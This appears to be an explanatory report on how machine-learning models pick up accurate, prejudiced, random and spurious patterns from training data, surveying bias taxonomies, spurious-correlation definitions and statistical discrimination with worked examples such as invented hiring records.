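# Knowledge, prejudice and noise in what AI models learn from data, and how to tell them apart

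## What a model learns from data and where its patterns come from

Machine learning builds software from examples. Instead of writing rules for spotting junk mail or finishing a sentence, a developer collects past cases and fits a mathematical model to them. The model then predicts new cases using regularities, which are statistical associations in the training data that help prediction, such as one word often appearing beside another. Some regularities are true of the world, such as the association between fever and infection. Some record unfair treatment or distorted portrayals of people. Others are accidents of how somebody gathered the data or how the training ran. These kinds are hard to tell apart because ordinary training does not separate them.

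*StereoTales* (2026), a multilingual study of stereotypes in open-ended output, found that all 23 models tested produced both benign and harmful associations about groups of people. Each model produced around 200 benign associations and between 20 and 45 harmful ones, and the harmful ones made up 15 per cent of the total. Whether an association is harmful does not determine whether it is true.

### How training works

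A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model makes a prediction for each example, and a function called the loss measures the gap between that prediction and the recorded answer as a single number. An optimisation algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the predictions improve over many repetitions.

For a language model the recorded answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The loss on one token is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "the nurse said that" the training text continues with "she" in 70 per cent of cases and "he" in the other 30. A model that gives "she" the probability q has an average loss of

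−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. The model does best by reproducing the proportion in the text. It makes no difference to the sum whether the 70 per cent reflects the nursing workforce, the habits of novelists, or a collection error that saved one hospital's newsletter a thousand times over.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this objective influences everything a language model later does. They list societal biases and spurious correlations among its effects, but their tests examined a simpler one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely string of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. That model is long out of date, but the result is a clear example of text frequencies affecting a task where they should not matter.

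Most models that people use are trained further after they learn to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for an openly published family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on smaller selected sets. This produced a base model, which has learned to predict text and little else. Post-training is the set of later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 models imitated worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the developers reward good outputs. For the 32-billion-parameter version, post-training took about 9 of some 56 days. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model more than the later tuning does because it lasts so much longer, though duration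 is a rough guide to influence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With the label y coded as +1 or −1, a feature's usefulness is the average of y · f(x) over the distribution the examples come from. Training that minimises an ordinary classification loss distinguishes features only by their usefulness.

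In their experiment, the researchers took ordinary photographs and picked a new category for each one at random. They altered the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, until an existing classifier put the photograph in the new category, and then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. Yet a fresh classifier trained on these photographs still scored well on the original, unaltered test photographs. The invisible signals therefore helped predict the correct categories, and ordinary training had already been using them. The paper is about tampering with images, not prejudice, but the argument carries over, because a loss that treats a cat's ears and an imperceptible texture alike will also treat job skills and gender alike.

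Models do not learn every useful feature equally well. A feature adds little if others already supply the same information, and a rare feature gives the model few examples to learn from.

### An invented set of hiring records

A hypothetical firm has files on 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women. Half of each group has the training the job requires, and men and women with the same training do the job equally well. Past managers favoured trained applicants but also discriminated against women. They hired 60 per cent of the trained men but 40 per cent of the trained women, and 20 per cent of the untrained men but 8 per cent of the untrained women. The firm numbered the files in the order the applications arrived, so the last digit is meaningless. By chance, the managers hired 41 of the 100 applicants whose file number ends in 7, compared with 279, or 31 per cent, of the other 900.

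A developer trains a model to predict from these files whom the managers hired. All three columns help. The hiring rate was 50 per cent with training and 14 per cent without, 40 per cent for men and 24 per cent for women, and 41 per cent for numbers ending in 7 against 31 per cent for the rest. Applying the formula of Ilyas and colleagues to these 1,000 files gives a usefulness of 0.36 for training, 0.16 for being a man and 0.06 for the digit. The training column matters most only because its usefulness is the largest.

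The routine way to catch the file-number pattern is to test the model on records it has not seen. Among the next 1,000 applicants, those with numbers ending in 7 will on average do no better than the others. With ten possible last digits, chance alone gives at least one of them a gap as wide as the original about 40 per cent of the time. The same test will not catch the gender pattern if the same managers are still hiring, because the pattern recurs in the new files and a model that marks women down will score better than one that does not. Deleting the gender column is not enough either, since other columns, such as attendance at a women's college, carry some of the same information.

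Part of the trouble is that the model predicts whom these managers would hire, while the firm presumably wants people who will do the job well. The record of past hiring is a proxy for job performance, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for the one the firm wants to know. The gender pattern is correct as a forecast of the managers' decisions but false as a statement about women's ability.

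### Where a pattern came from and what standing it has

Calling the gender pattern "biased" combines two separate questions. One is about its source, the process that put it into the data. The other is about its standing, which includes whether it is true and of what, whether it distorts the facts about people or wrongs them, and whether a model should rely on it.

The best argument for separating injustice from inaccuracy comes from legal philosophy. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data record. If sexist managers write performance reviews that understate how good women are at their jobs, removing the sexism would make the data more accurate. But if discrimination has kept Black workers in low-paid jobs, a dataset of their earnings can be fully accurate and still contain the injustice,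 because injustice produced the earnings. Hellman expects errors caused by injustice to become rarer as data collection improves, which would leave a growing share of the problem in accurate data. Whether it is wrong to act on such data is a separate moral question.

Source and standing combine freely, as some illustrative patterns show.

| Pattern | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Managers hired trained applicants more often | Historical: past choices based on skill | Accurate, and a sound basis for prediction |
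| Managers hired women less often | Systemic: discrimination | Accurate about the managers; prejudiced as a judgement of ability |
| Pupils from poor districts leave school with fewer job skills | Systemic: unjust school funding | Accurate, yet it rests on unfair treatment |
| All three recruits from one small town did badly | Random: three cases | Prejudiced if the firm holds it against the town |
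| File numbers ending in 7 did well | Random | Spurious |
| Bridegrooms wear dark suits | Collection artefact: mostly Western photographs | Spurious in a model for worldwide use |

Knowing where a pattern comes from helps in choosing a remedy. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague is building a model to rate job candidates, and it scores women low. He also adds records of women, but nothing changes, because his model learns from ratings people gave, and the same kind of people rated the women he added.

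Standing depends on the claim, the place and the date. It was accurate in 2018 to say that women made up 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. In the first version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion. They leave the decision to a group that includes the people the results affect, and note that their decision may go against the data even where the data mirror the world perfectly. Google had by then changed its results to show more women.

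### Published classifications of bias

Most of the literature uses the single word "bias" for all of this, and authors divide it up differently. Suresh and Guttag divide it by the stage at which harm enters. Their first version listed six sources of harm, and the 2021 revision lists seven, which they say can overlap.

Historical bias arises when the world as it is or was leads to a harmful model, even if the data are perfectly sampled and measured. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some part of the population. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in Indian or Pakistani photographs. Measurement bias comes from poor proxies, as when a company inspects one factory more often than another and so records more mistakes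 there. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same words or other data mean different things. For example, a phrase that looks like a threat in a Chicago teenager's tweet may be a lyric by a local rapper.

The remaining sources of bias lie further from the data. Learning bias, which was added later, comes from modelling choices that widen performance gaps, such as shrinking a model until it preserves mainly the most frequent features. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common face benchmarks, so poor performance on them barely showed in the results. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for a purpose it was not built for, such as setting the length of a prison sentence with a tool meant to predict reoffending.

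Suresh and Guttag also give a small formalism that explains the colleague's failure. Let X and Y be the characteristics and outcome of interest. A sampling step s selects people from the population, and measurement steps r and t replace X and Y with recorded stand-ins, X′ and Y′. The model learns a function from X′ to Y′. Collecting more data changes only s. If t is faulty, as with prejudiced ratings, every additional record goes through the same faulty measurement.

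The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead classifies bias by its cause. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), its Special Publication 1270, distinguishes systemic, human, and statistical or computational bias. Systemic bias results from institutional procedures that favour some social groups over others. It does not require conscious prejudice, since people may merely be following existing rules. Human bias is systematic error in how people think, such as noticing only what confirms a belief. Statistical bias arises when a sample does not represent the population. The publication defines statistical bias as systematic error, in contrast to random error, which balances out on average. Pure noise thus falls outside the scheme, although over-fitting, or learning noise as if it were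 signal, is on its list of statistical biases.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, use only two categories of bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. It can come from sampling, as when a model that predicts reoffending before trial learns only from defendants whom judges released, since the others had no chance to reoffend. It can also come from measurement, as when credit records leave out informal loans that immigrant communities have repaid. Societal bias remains when the data are representative and accurate but record objectionable social structures. Mitchell and colleagues add that models will reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns are predictive.

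Researchers classify the bias in arrest records in different ways. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, so the same amount of crime there leads to more arrests. Suresh and Guttag call using arrests to measure crime measurement bias, while Hellman would class it as injustice that affects accuracy. In NIST's scheme, the policing is a systemic bias and the mismeasurement is a statistical one. Mitchell and colleagues use the case to show that their two categories, statistical and societal bias, overlap. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias but not the societal bias, because social conditions shape crime rates and even the definition of a crime.

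"Historical" is the least consistently used of these words. Schwartz and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "systemic", while Suresh and Guttag use it for a harm that remains even when the data are perfect.

### Terms and their meanings

From here on, a historical pattern is a regularity that reflects past conditions, which may or may not still hold. It can be harmless, like the frequency of the word "telegram" in old novels. A systemic pattern comes from how institutions treat, measure, label or portray people. A random pattern, or noise, is due to chance in the sample, the labels or the training run, and would not recur in a fresh sample or run. A collection artefact comes from how someone gathered a dataset, and it is stable within that dataset but fails elsewhere.

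This report uses three terms to evaluate the patterns a model learns. An accurate generalisation is a statement about a group that matches the relevant statistics for a stated place and time. A prejudiced association distorts the facts about a group, rests on unfair treatment, or wrongs people when somebody acts on it. It only has to meet one of these conditions, so an association can be both accurate and prejudiced. A spurious correlation is one that a model should not rely on, though authors differ on why.

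The random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, depend on a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently, and those differences are noise. The harmful associations in *StereoTales* were largely the same across models from different companies, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain most of them. This similarity doesn't show whether the common cause is the world, the way people write about it, or overlap between the companies' training sets.

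A confounder is a factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate. If older applicants are more likely to have both a driving licence and a long list of references, having a licence will predict having many references, although neither causes the other. An intervention avoids this problem by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, such as altering only the name on an application. Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a given model behaviour.

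Reference statistics are outside figures, such as a labour survey, against which researchers compare a model's associations. Amplification means that a group skew is stronger in the model than in those figures or in its training data. This can easily happen. At the invented firm, managers hired 40 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women. If a model learns the exact hiring rate for each combination of training and gender, and recommends everyone whose chance of being hired exceeds one half, it will recommend all the trained men, who are half of the male applicants, and no women.

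## When a correlation counts as spurious

Definitions of a spurious correlation conflict. Under the oldest, which comes from statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither directly causes the other and they go together by chance or because of a confounder. On a popular account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second.

### Correlation without causation

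Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, illustrate the statistical definition with the moon. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range (the gap between high and low water) and the brightness of the night, so the two rise and fall together although neither causes the other. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is dependable, and a person without a tide table could predict the tide fairly well from the light. Bell and Wang compare it with an apparent link between the moon's phase and air pollution, which came from an unlucky sample and vanished in a new one. Both correlations are spurious under the statistical definition, though only the first is useful for prediction.

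*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies AI agents that store and reuse records of past tasks, still uses this definition, counting an association as spurious if it does not reflect a real causal relationship. Most machine-learning researchers, however, are concerned with whether a correlation will hold in new data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes the statistical definition but explains that spurious features are dangerous because they tend to change when real-world data shift. This assumes that causes keep their effects from one setting to the next, while other correlations may not hold.

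In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested that assumption. For each prediction task, they compared models trained only on the features that influence the outcome with models trained on all available features. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task, both on familiar data and in new settings. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new settings.

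*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that this is unsurprising, because some non-causal features were stable across the settings, several causal ones were not, and Nastl and Hardt had not checked for stability before choosing. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of causal prediction. The paper also concedes that being causal and being stable are different properties, so "non-causal" does not mean "unreliable".

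Non-causal features can also help when the causal ones are poorly measured. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) analyses linear models whose features share a common cause. A well-specified model gives the non-causal features no weight on average, but they gain weight once the causal features contain measurement error. Similarly, a nurse with an unreliable thermometer has good reason to notice whether a patient looks flushed.

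### Testing single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much stricter definition for language. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, usually the presence of a particular word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that language understanding is such a task, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

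This includes the correlation between "amazing" and praise in film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word does go with praise in ordinary reviews, and that using it makes sense if the aim is to label reviews accurately. They object to relying on it when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses opinions.

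Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model this as a bias in how the data is collected. Suppose someone draws reviews from a pool in which half of those containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever they draw a negative review containing the word, they discard it with probability r and draw again. This is only a rough model of how human habits affect a dataset, but it is easy to analyse.

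Let f be the share of the pool that contains the word. A draw produces a positive review with the word with probability f/2, and leads to a discard and a fresh start with probability fr/2. The share P of the finished dataset that is positive and contains the word therefore satisfies

P = f/2 + (fr/2)P, so P = f/(2 − fr).

The share Q that contains the word, whatever the label, satisfies

Q = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2)Q, so Q = f(2 − r)/(2 − fr).

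Dividing P by Q gives the probability that a review with the word is positive:

p(y | x) = 1/(2 − r).

The word's frequency cancels out. The probability is 0.5 if the person discards no reviews, 0.526 if they discard one in ten of the negative reviews containing the word (r = 0.1), and 1 if they discard all of them.

A standard test checks whether chance could explain such a gap. If a proportion p̂ of the n examples containing the word have the label, and p₀ is the proportion expected without bias, then

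z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z measures the gap between p̂ and p₀ in those units. If p̂ is 0.526 and p₀ is 0.5, z is about 0.5 for 100 examples, and chance could easily produce a gap that large. For 10,000 examples z is about 5.3, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten million tries.

The collection bias is the same in both cases. More data from the same process reduces the random scatter around 0.526, which makes the bias easier to detect, but it does not bring the figure back to 0.5. Recruiting more people to write or label examples helps only to the extent that their biases differ. Gardner and colleagues argue informally that unrelated biases will tend to cancel out, while those from a shared society or from the task's instructions will remain.

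Testing many words at once also produces false alarms. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). It contains about 28,000 different words. If none had any bias, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still flag about 280 of them. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This gives 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036, so a word is flagged only if its z reaches about 4.96. The chance of any false alarm across the whole vocabulary is then at most 1 per cent. In the two-label example, a word with r = 0.1 would typically need to appear about 8,900 times to reach this threshold.

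Many words in SNLI crossed that threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which had the strongest statistical link to the neutral label, and "there", which had the strongest link to entailment. To see whether models pick up such links, the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI single words, one at a time, and left the rest of the input blank. On average, the model gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

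The test can't distinguish a sound reason for hiring from a discriminatory one. In the invented hiring records from the previous section, managers hired 32 per cent of the 1,000 applicants. With that as p₀, z is about 8.6 for having the required training, 3.8 for being a man and 1.9 for a file number ending in 7. The corrected threshold for twelve features (ten final digits, training and gender) is about 3.1, so the test rightly ignores the file number but flags both training and gender.

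### Changing a word and changing the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all single-word correlations alike. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, and that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise in their reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

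The difference is whether the label is invariant to the feature, meaning that changing the feature while leaving the rest of the example alone never changes the label. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that this property can hold when Gardner and colleagues' criterion does not, and vice versa.

Each sentence in the grammar consists of a dish, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza turned out to be delicious". A dish and an opinion are drawn at random first. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and 80 per cent of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict sentiment, but swapping it for "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, which depends only on the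 verb and adjective. On a website whose reviewers prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a model that had learned to associate pizza with praise would do badly.

The grammar then generates a phrase to express the opinion. Praise uses a plain verb and a good adjective ("is delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a bad adjective ("isn't disappointing"). A complaint uses a plain verb and a bad adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a good adjective. If both probabilities are one half, good adjectives appear equally often in praise and complaints, and so do negated verbs. Neither "delicious" nor "isn't" then gives any information about the opinion on its own, but changing "isn't" to "is" always reverses the meaning.

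More ordinary settings produce the opposite mismatch. If β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9, good adjectives appear in 90 per cent of praise and 10 per cent of complaints. "Delicious" is then spurious under Gardner and colleagues' definition, even though the data collection was sound and the word helps determine the sentiment. In this grammar, single words carry no information only if α is exactly zero and β₊ and β₋ are exactly one half. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so real language would almost never meet them all.

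Eisenstein considers the correlations most worth removing to be those like the pizza example, where a feature is informative but changing it would not change the label. Finding them takes knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a review's sentiment should not depend on which actors are in the film, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

Negation is harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He define two probabilities in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither the feature nor a given label would produce that label. A director's name, such as "Spielberg", has low necessity and low sufficiency for a review's sentiment. The word "not" often has high necessity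 for contradiction but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so "not" counts as spurious even though a perfect reader would need it. They admit that their definition, read strictly, may make every feature in language spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of methods for locating concepts inside models, instead calls a feature spurious if it is predictive but not causally necessary. By that standard, "not" is legitimate in sentences where removing it would change the label. The difference matters in practice to a developer who wants a model to ignore directors' names but still use "not".

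Whether a feature passes a causal test also depends on what the label measures. If a researcher changed the name on an application from a man's to a woman's, the managers at the invented firm would be less likely to hire the applicant. Gender is therefore a cause of their decisions, so it is not spurious under the statistical definition or Eisenstein's test when a model predicts those decisions. A prejudiced association can pass a causal test in this way because prejudice produced the labels. Gender would be spurious if the label were job performance, which does not depend on the name.

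### Whether a model uses the correlation

A correlation in the data does no harm if the model does not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that tests whether a classifier uses one. A language model proposes surface patterns, and the program keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, and the program checks whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

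They applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training both on MNLI, a dataset with the same task as SNLI. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the test did not show that either model relied on it.

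The method also found no reliance on particular words in film reviews. The researchers expected this, because words of praise are how a review expresses its sentiment. The method's main weakness is that a rewrite can change more than the targeted pattern. When a rewrite removes several patterns at once, the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

Newer systems that use tools show the same kind of reliance. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent on factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and mathematics questions, which called for running code. The factual questions came with a formatting cue. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. The cue should not have affected the choice of tool but did, which is direct evidence of a spurious correlation in Eisenstein's sense.

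### Why balancing the data has limits

One way to remove a spurious correlation is to balance the dataset by adding or removing examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that too little balancing leaves some spurious correlations in place, while too much removes what the model should learn.

Their first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still get all four right by memorising pairs of words, and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Removing that shortcut requires balancing pairs too, and longer phrases then create the same problem. Words are not the only features involved.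 *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models learn to associate sentence structures (common sequences of parts of speech) with particular subject areas.

Their second example is XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input alone predicts the answer, but together they determine it. If a developer balances the pairs as well as the single inputs, each pair appears equally often with both answers, and a model has nothing left to learn. Likewise, a text dataset has no signal once every combination of words, up to the length of the longest document, is equally common with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the signal.

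They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. Much common sense consists of correlations with exceptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Facts about the world have exceptions too. Brasília, for example, has been Brazil's capital only since 1960. A model trained on data with these patterns balanced out would have no sensible default when the context is missing.

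Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as those linking professions to gender, because they want to discourage models from using these as defaults. The exception is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their statistical argument, because "people like gifts" and "nurses are women" are both generalisations that usually hold and sometimes fail. Someone has to decide that models should not use the second as a default, and balancing the data can only carry out that decision imperfectly.

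Partial balancing can still help with some features. Joshi and colleagues argue that it suits irrelevant features such as a film's title, which would be unrelated to sentiment without the collection bias. For necessary features such as negation, balancing did not make models equally accurate with and without the feature, and deleting the feature from a model's internal representation significantly worsened performance.

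Editing existing examples has a similar limitation. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong assumptions, that edits remove single-word correlations in practice only if they change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the label changed 43 per cent of the time for the typical edited word, and almost all the word correlations fell below the threshold. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations stayed about as strong as before.

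### Four working standards

Since the formal definitions conflict, Bell and Wang looked at what researchers do in practice. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, drew 200 at random from the 713 they found, and kept the 49 that were relevant. They then added 16 that other papers often cited. In these 65 papers, researchers tended to set causation aside and judge correlations by their effects. Bell and Wang identify four standards:

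- **Relevance:** the correlation bears on the task.
- **Generalisability:** it holds in data the model has not seen.
- **Human-likeness:** a person doing the same task would use it.
- **Harmfulness:** using it does no social or ethical harm.

Some correlations are spurious by every standard, such as the one a pneumonia detector learns when it relies on a metal marker in hospital X-rays. Others are spurious by some standards but not all. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups attract more abuse. Bell and Wang describe this as a true and stable fact, so a moderation system that associates the word "gay" with abuse may pass on generalisability, at least where abusers keep the same targets. It fails on relevance if the task is to judge what a comment says about people, since naming a group is not an insult. Whether it passes on human-likeness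 depends on which human it is compared with, since a careful moderator would read the whole sentence but a hurried one might react to the word. It fails on harmfulness because it would remove innocent posts that mention the group, many of them written by its members.

Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments show that a better model does not necessarily solve the problem. RoBERTa was less prone than BERT to the shortcuts in sentence pairs. On a large set of online comments, however, its accuracy for the combination of identity group and label where it did worst was 55.7 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for BERT. Rebalancing by the patterns their program had found raised both figures to about 72 per cent.

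Even the harm standard can give conflicting results. With another correction method, the program's patterns gave higher accuracy than simple word statistics on harmless comments mentioning each of eight groups, which meant fewer false alarms. But they gave lower accuracy on abusive comments mentioning the same groups, which meant more missed abuse.

Each standard also leaves something unstated. In ImageNet, a picture of an angler holding a fish is labelled only "tench". The angler is irrelevant only because the available labels include the fish and not the person. Generalisability needs a list of the settings that matter, because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Human-likeness assumes a settled account of how people think, but much of the psychological evidence comes from rich Western societies. Applying the harm standard requires first deciding whether to show the world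 as it is or as it might become, the question raised by the image search for "CEO".

These differences matter when researchers compare remedies. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. The paper advises developers to choose a method using the benchmark most like their own problem, so they need to understand that problem first.

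### Two explanations for the same data

Even a developer who has settled on a causal definition may be unable to apply it. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) constructs two processes that produce identical data, but the spurious feature in one is the causal feature in the other. The example uses two equally large batches of labelled pictures, each showing the digit 0 or 1 in one of two colours. In the first process, the digit's shape determines the label, with some random errors, and somebody then colours the digit to match the label most of the time. In the second, the colour determines the label and the shape follows the label.

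| Process and batch | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape determines label, batch 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape determines label, batch 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour determines label, batch 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour determines label, batch 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Both batches mixed, either process | 75% | 85% |

Once the batches are mixed, each combination of shape, colour and label is as common under one process as under the other. For instance, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75 per cent of pictures under either process. No analysis of the mixed pictures, however many there are, can show which feature is spurious. Lin and colleagues prove that any such mixture has a rival explanation with different spurious features.

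Knowing which batch each picture came from solves this example, because the feature that determines the label matches it equally often in both batches. On new pictures where the spurious feature was usually misleading, a method given the true batches scored 66.4 per cent when shape determined the label and 84.7 per cent when colour did. A method that had to infer the batches scored 67.2 and 17.8 per cent in the same two cases. Its built-in assumption happened to suit the first case. Dates, locations or other background information can sometimes stand in for missing batch labels.

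Such information still cannot settle every case. Suppose the hiring developer obtains records from ten firms whose managers all discriminate against women to the same degree. The gender pattern is stable across these firms, so a method that selects stable features will keep it. To reject it, the developer has to decide, on grounds from outside the hiring files, either that the model should predict job performance, which requires finding a fair measure of it, or that marking women down is wrong even when it predicts the recorded outcome.

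## When an accurate generalisation is still prejudice

A manager may mark down members of a group out of dislike, or because the group's average really is lower, and economists model the two motives separately. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that leads some employers to give up profit to avoid working with a group. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer without any such dislike cannot see directly how good an applicant is and so uses the applicant's group as a clue. A model trained to minimise prediction error resembles the second employer, since it has no dislikes but uses group membership whenever doing so improves the forecast. Philosophers disagree about whether using group membership this way can be prejudiced even when the statistics are right.

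### How much a group average should count

Suppose, with invented figures, that applicants from a rich district average 60 points for job performance and applicants from a poor district average 50. Within each district the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically fall from the average, is about 10. The firm also gives every applicant a test, which measures performance with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The most accurate way to combine the test score with the district average is

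estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × district average, where w = σ²/(σ² + s²).

Here σ is the spread within the district and s is the test's error, so w is 100/125, or 0.8. If an applicant from each district scores 70, the estimates are 68 for the rich district and 66 for the poor one. A ten-point gap between the districts justifies only a two-point gap between the applicants' estimates. If each applicant takes four such tests and averages 70, that gap falls to about 0.6, and with a perfect test the district would not matter. A manager who treats the applicant from the poor district as a 50 is making a mistake, even though 50 is the correct average for that district.

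The firm can also count the average twice. Suppose the testing company has already applied the formula and reports 68 and 66 instead of the raw scores. If the firm applies the formula again, it gets 66.4 and 62.8, and the gap grows from 2 points to 3.6.

Double counting also happens when the firm already knows the fact that explains the gap. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants from the rich district took a training course, but only 30 per cent from the poor one did. In both districts, people average 64 with the course and 44 without it, which produces the district averages of 60 and 50. If both applicants took the course, the right average for both is 64, and the district adds no information. With a standard deviation of 5 among people who took the course, the estimate is 67 for both. Any further deduction would penalise the second applicant because her neighbours missed a course that she took.

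Phelps also showed that two groups with the same average can fare differently if the test is less reliable for one of them. If both groups average 55 and the test error is 5 for the first and 10 for the second, a score of 75 gives an estimate of 71 for someone in the first group and 65 for someone in the second. Strong applicants from the second group therefore lose out, although the groups are equally good on average. Weak applicants from the second group gain, because a score of 35 gives them an estimate of 45, compared with 39 in the first group.

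All of this assumes that the manager knows the true averages. If the manager wrongly believes that the poor district averages 40, the estimate for its applicant falls from 66 to 64. A researcher who assumes accurate beliefs would attribute the extra two points to dislike. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) warn against this error in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. One way to distinguish false beliefs from dislike is to tell employers the correct figures, which should reduce only the discrimination that rests on false beliefs.

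### Base rates at the Cosmos Club

The best-known philosophical example happened in 1995, when the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all the attendants were Black. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that the woman's guess fitted the base rates, since a Black man at the club was more likely to be an attendant than a member.

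Ignoring base rates is normally a mistake. In an example Gendler takes from a CIA manual, a pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him. Only 15 per cent of the fighters in the area are Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake another 17 for Cambodian, so his report has only a 41 per cent chance of being right. Most people estimate the chance at well above half.

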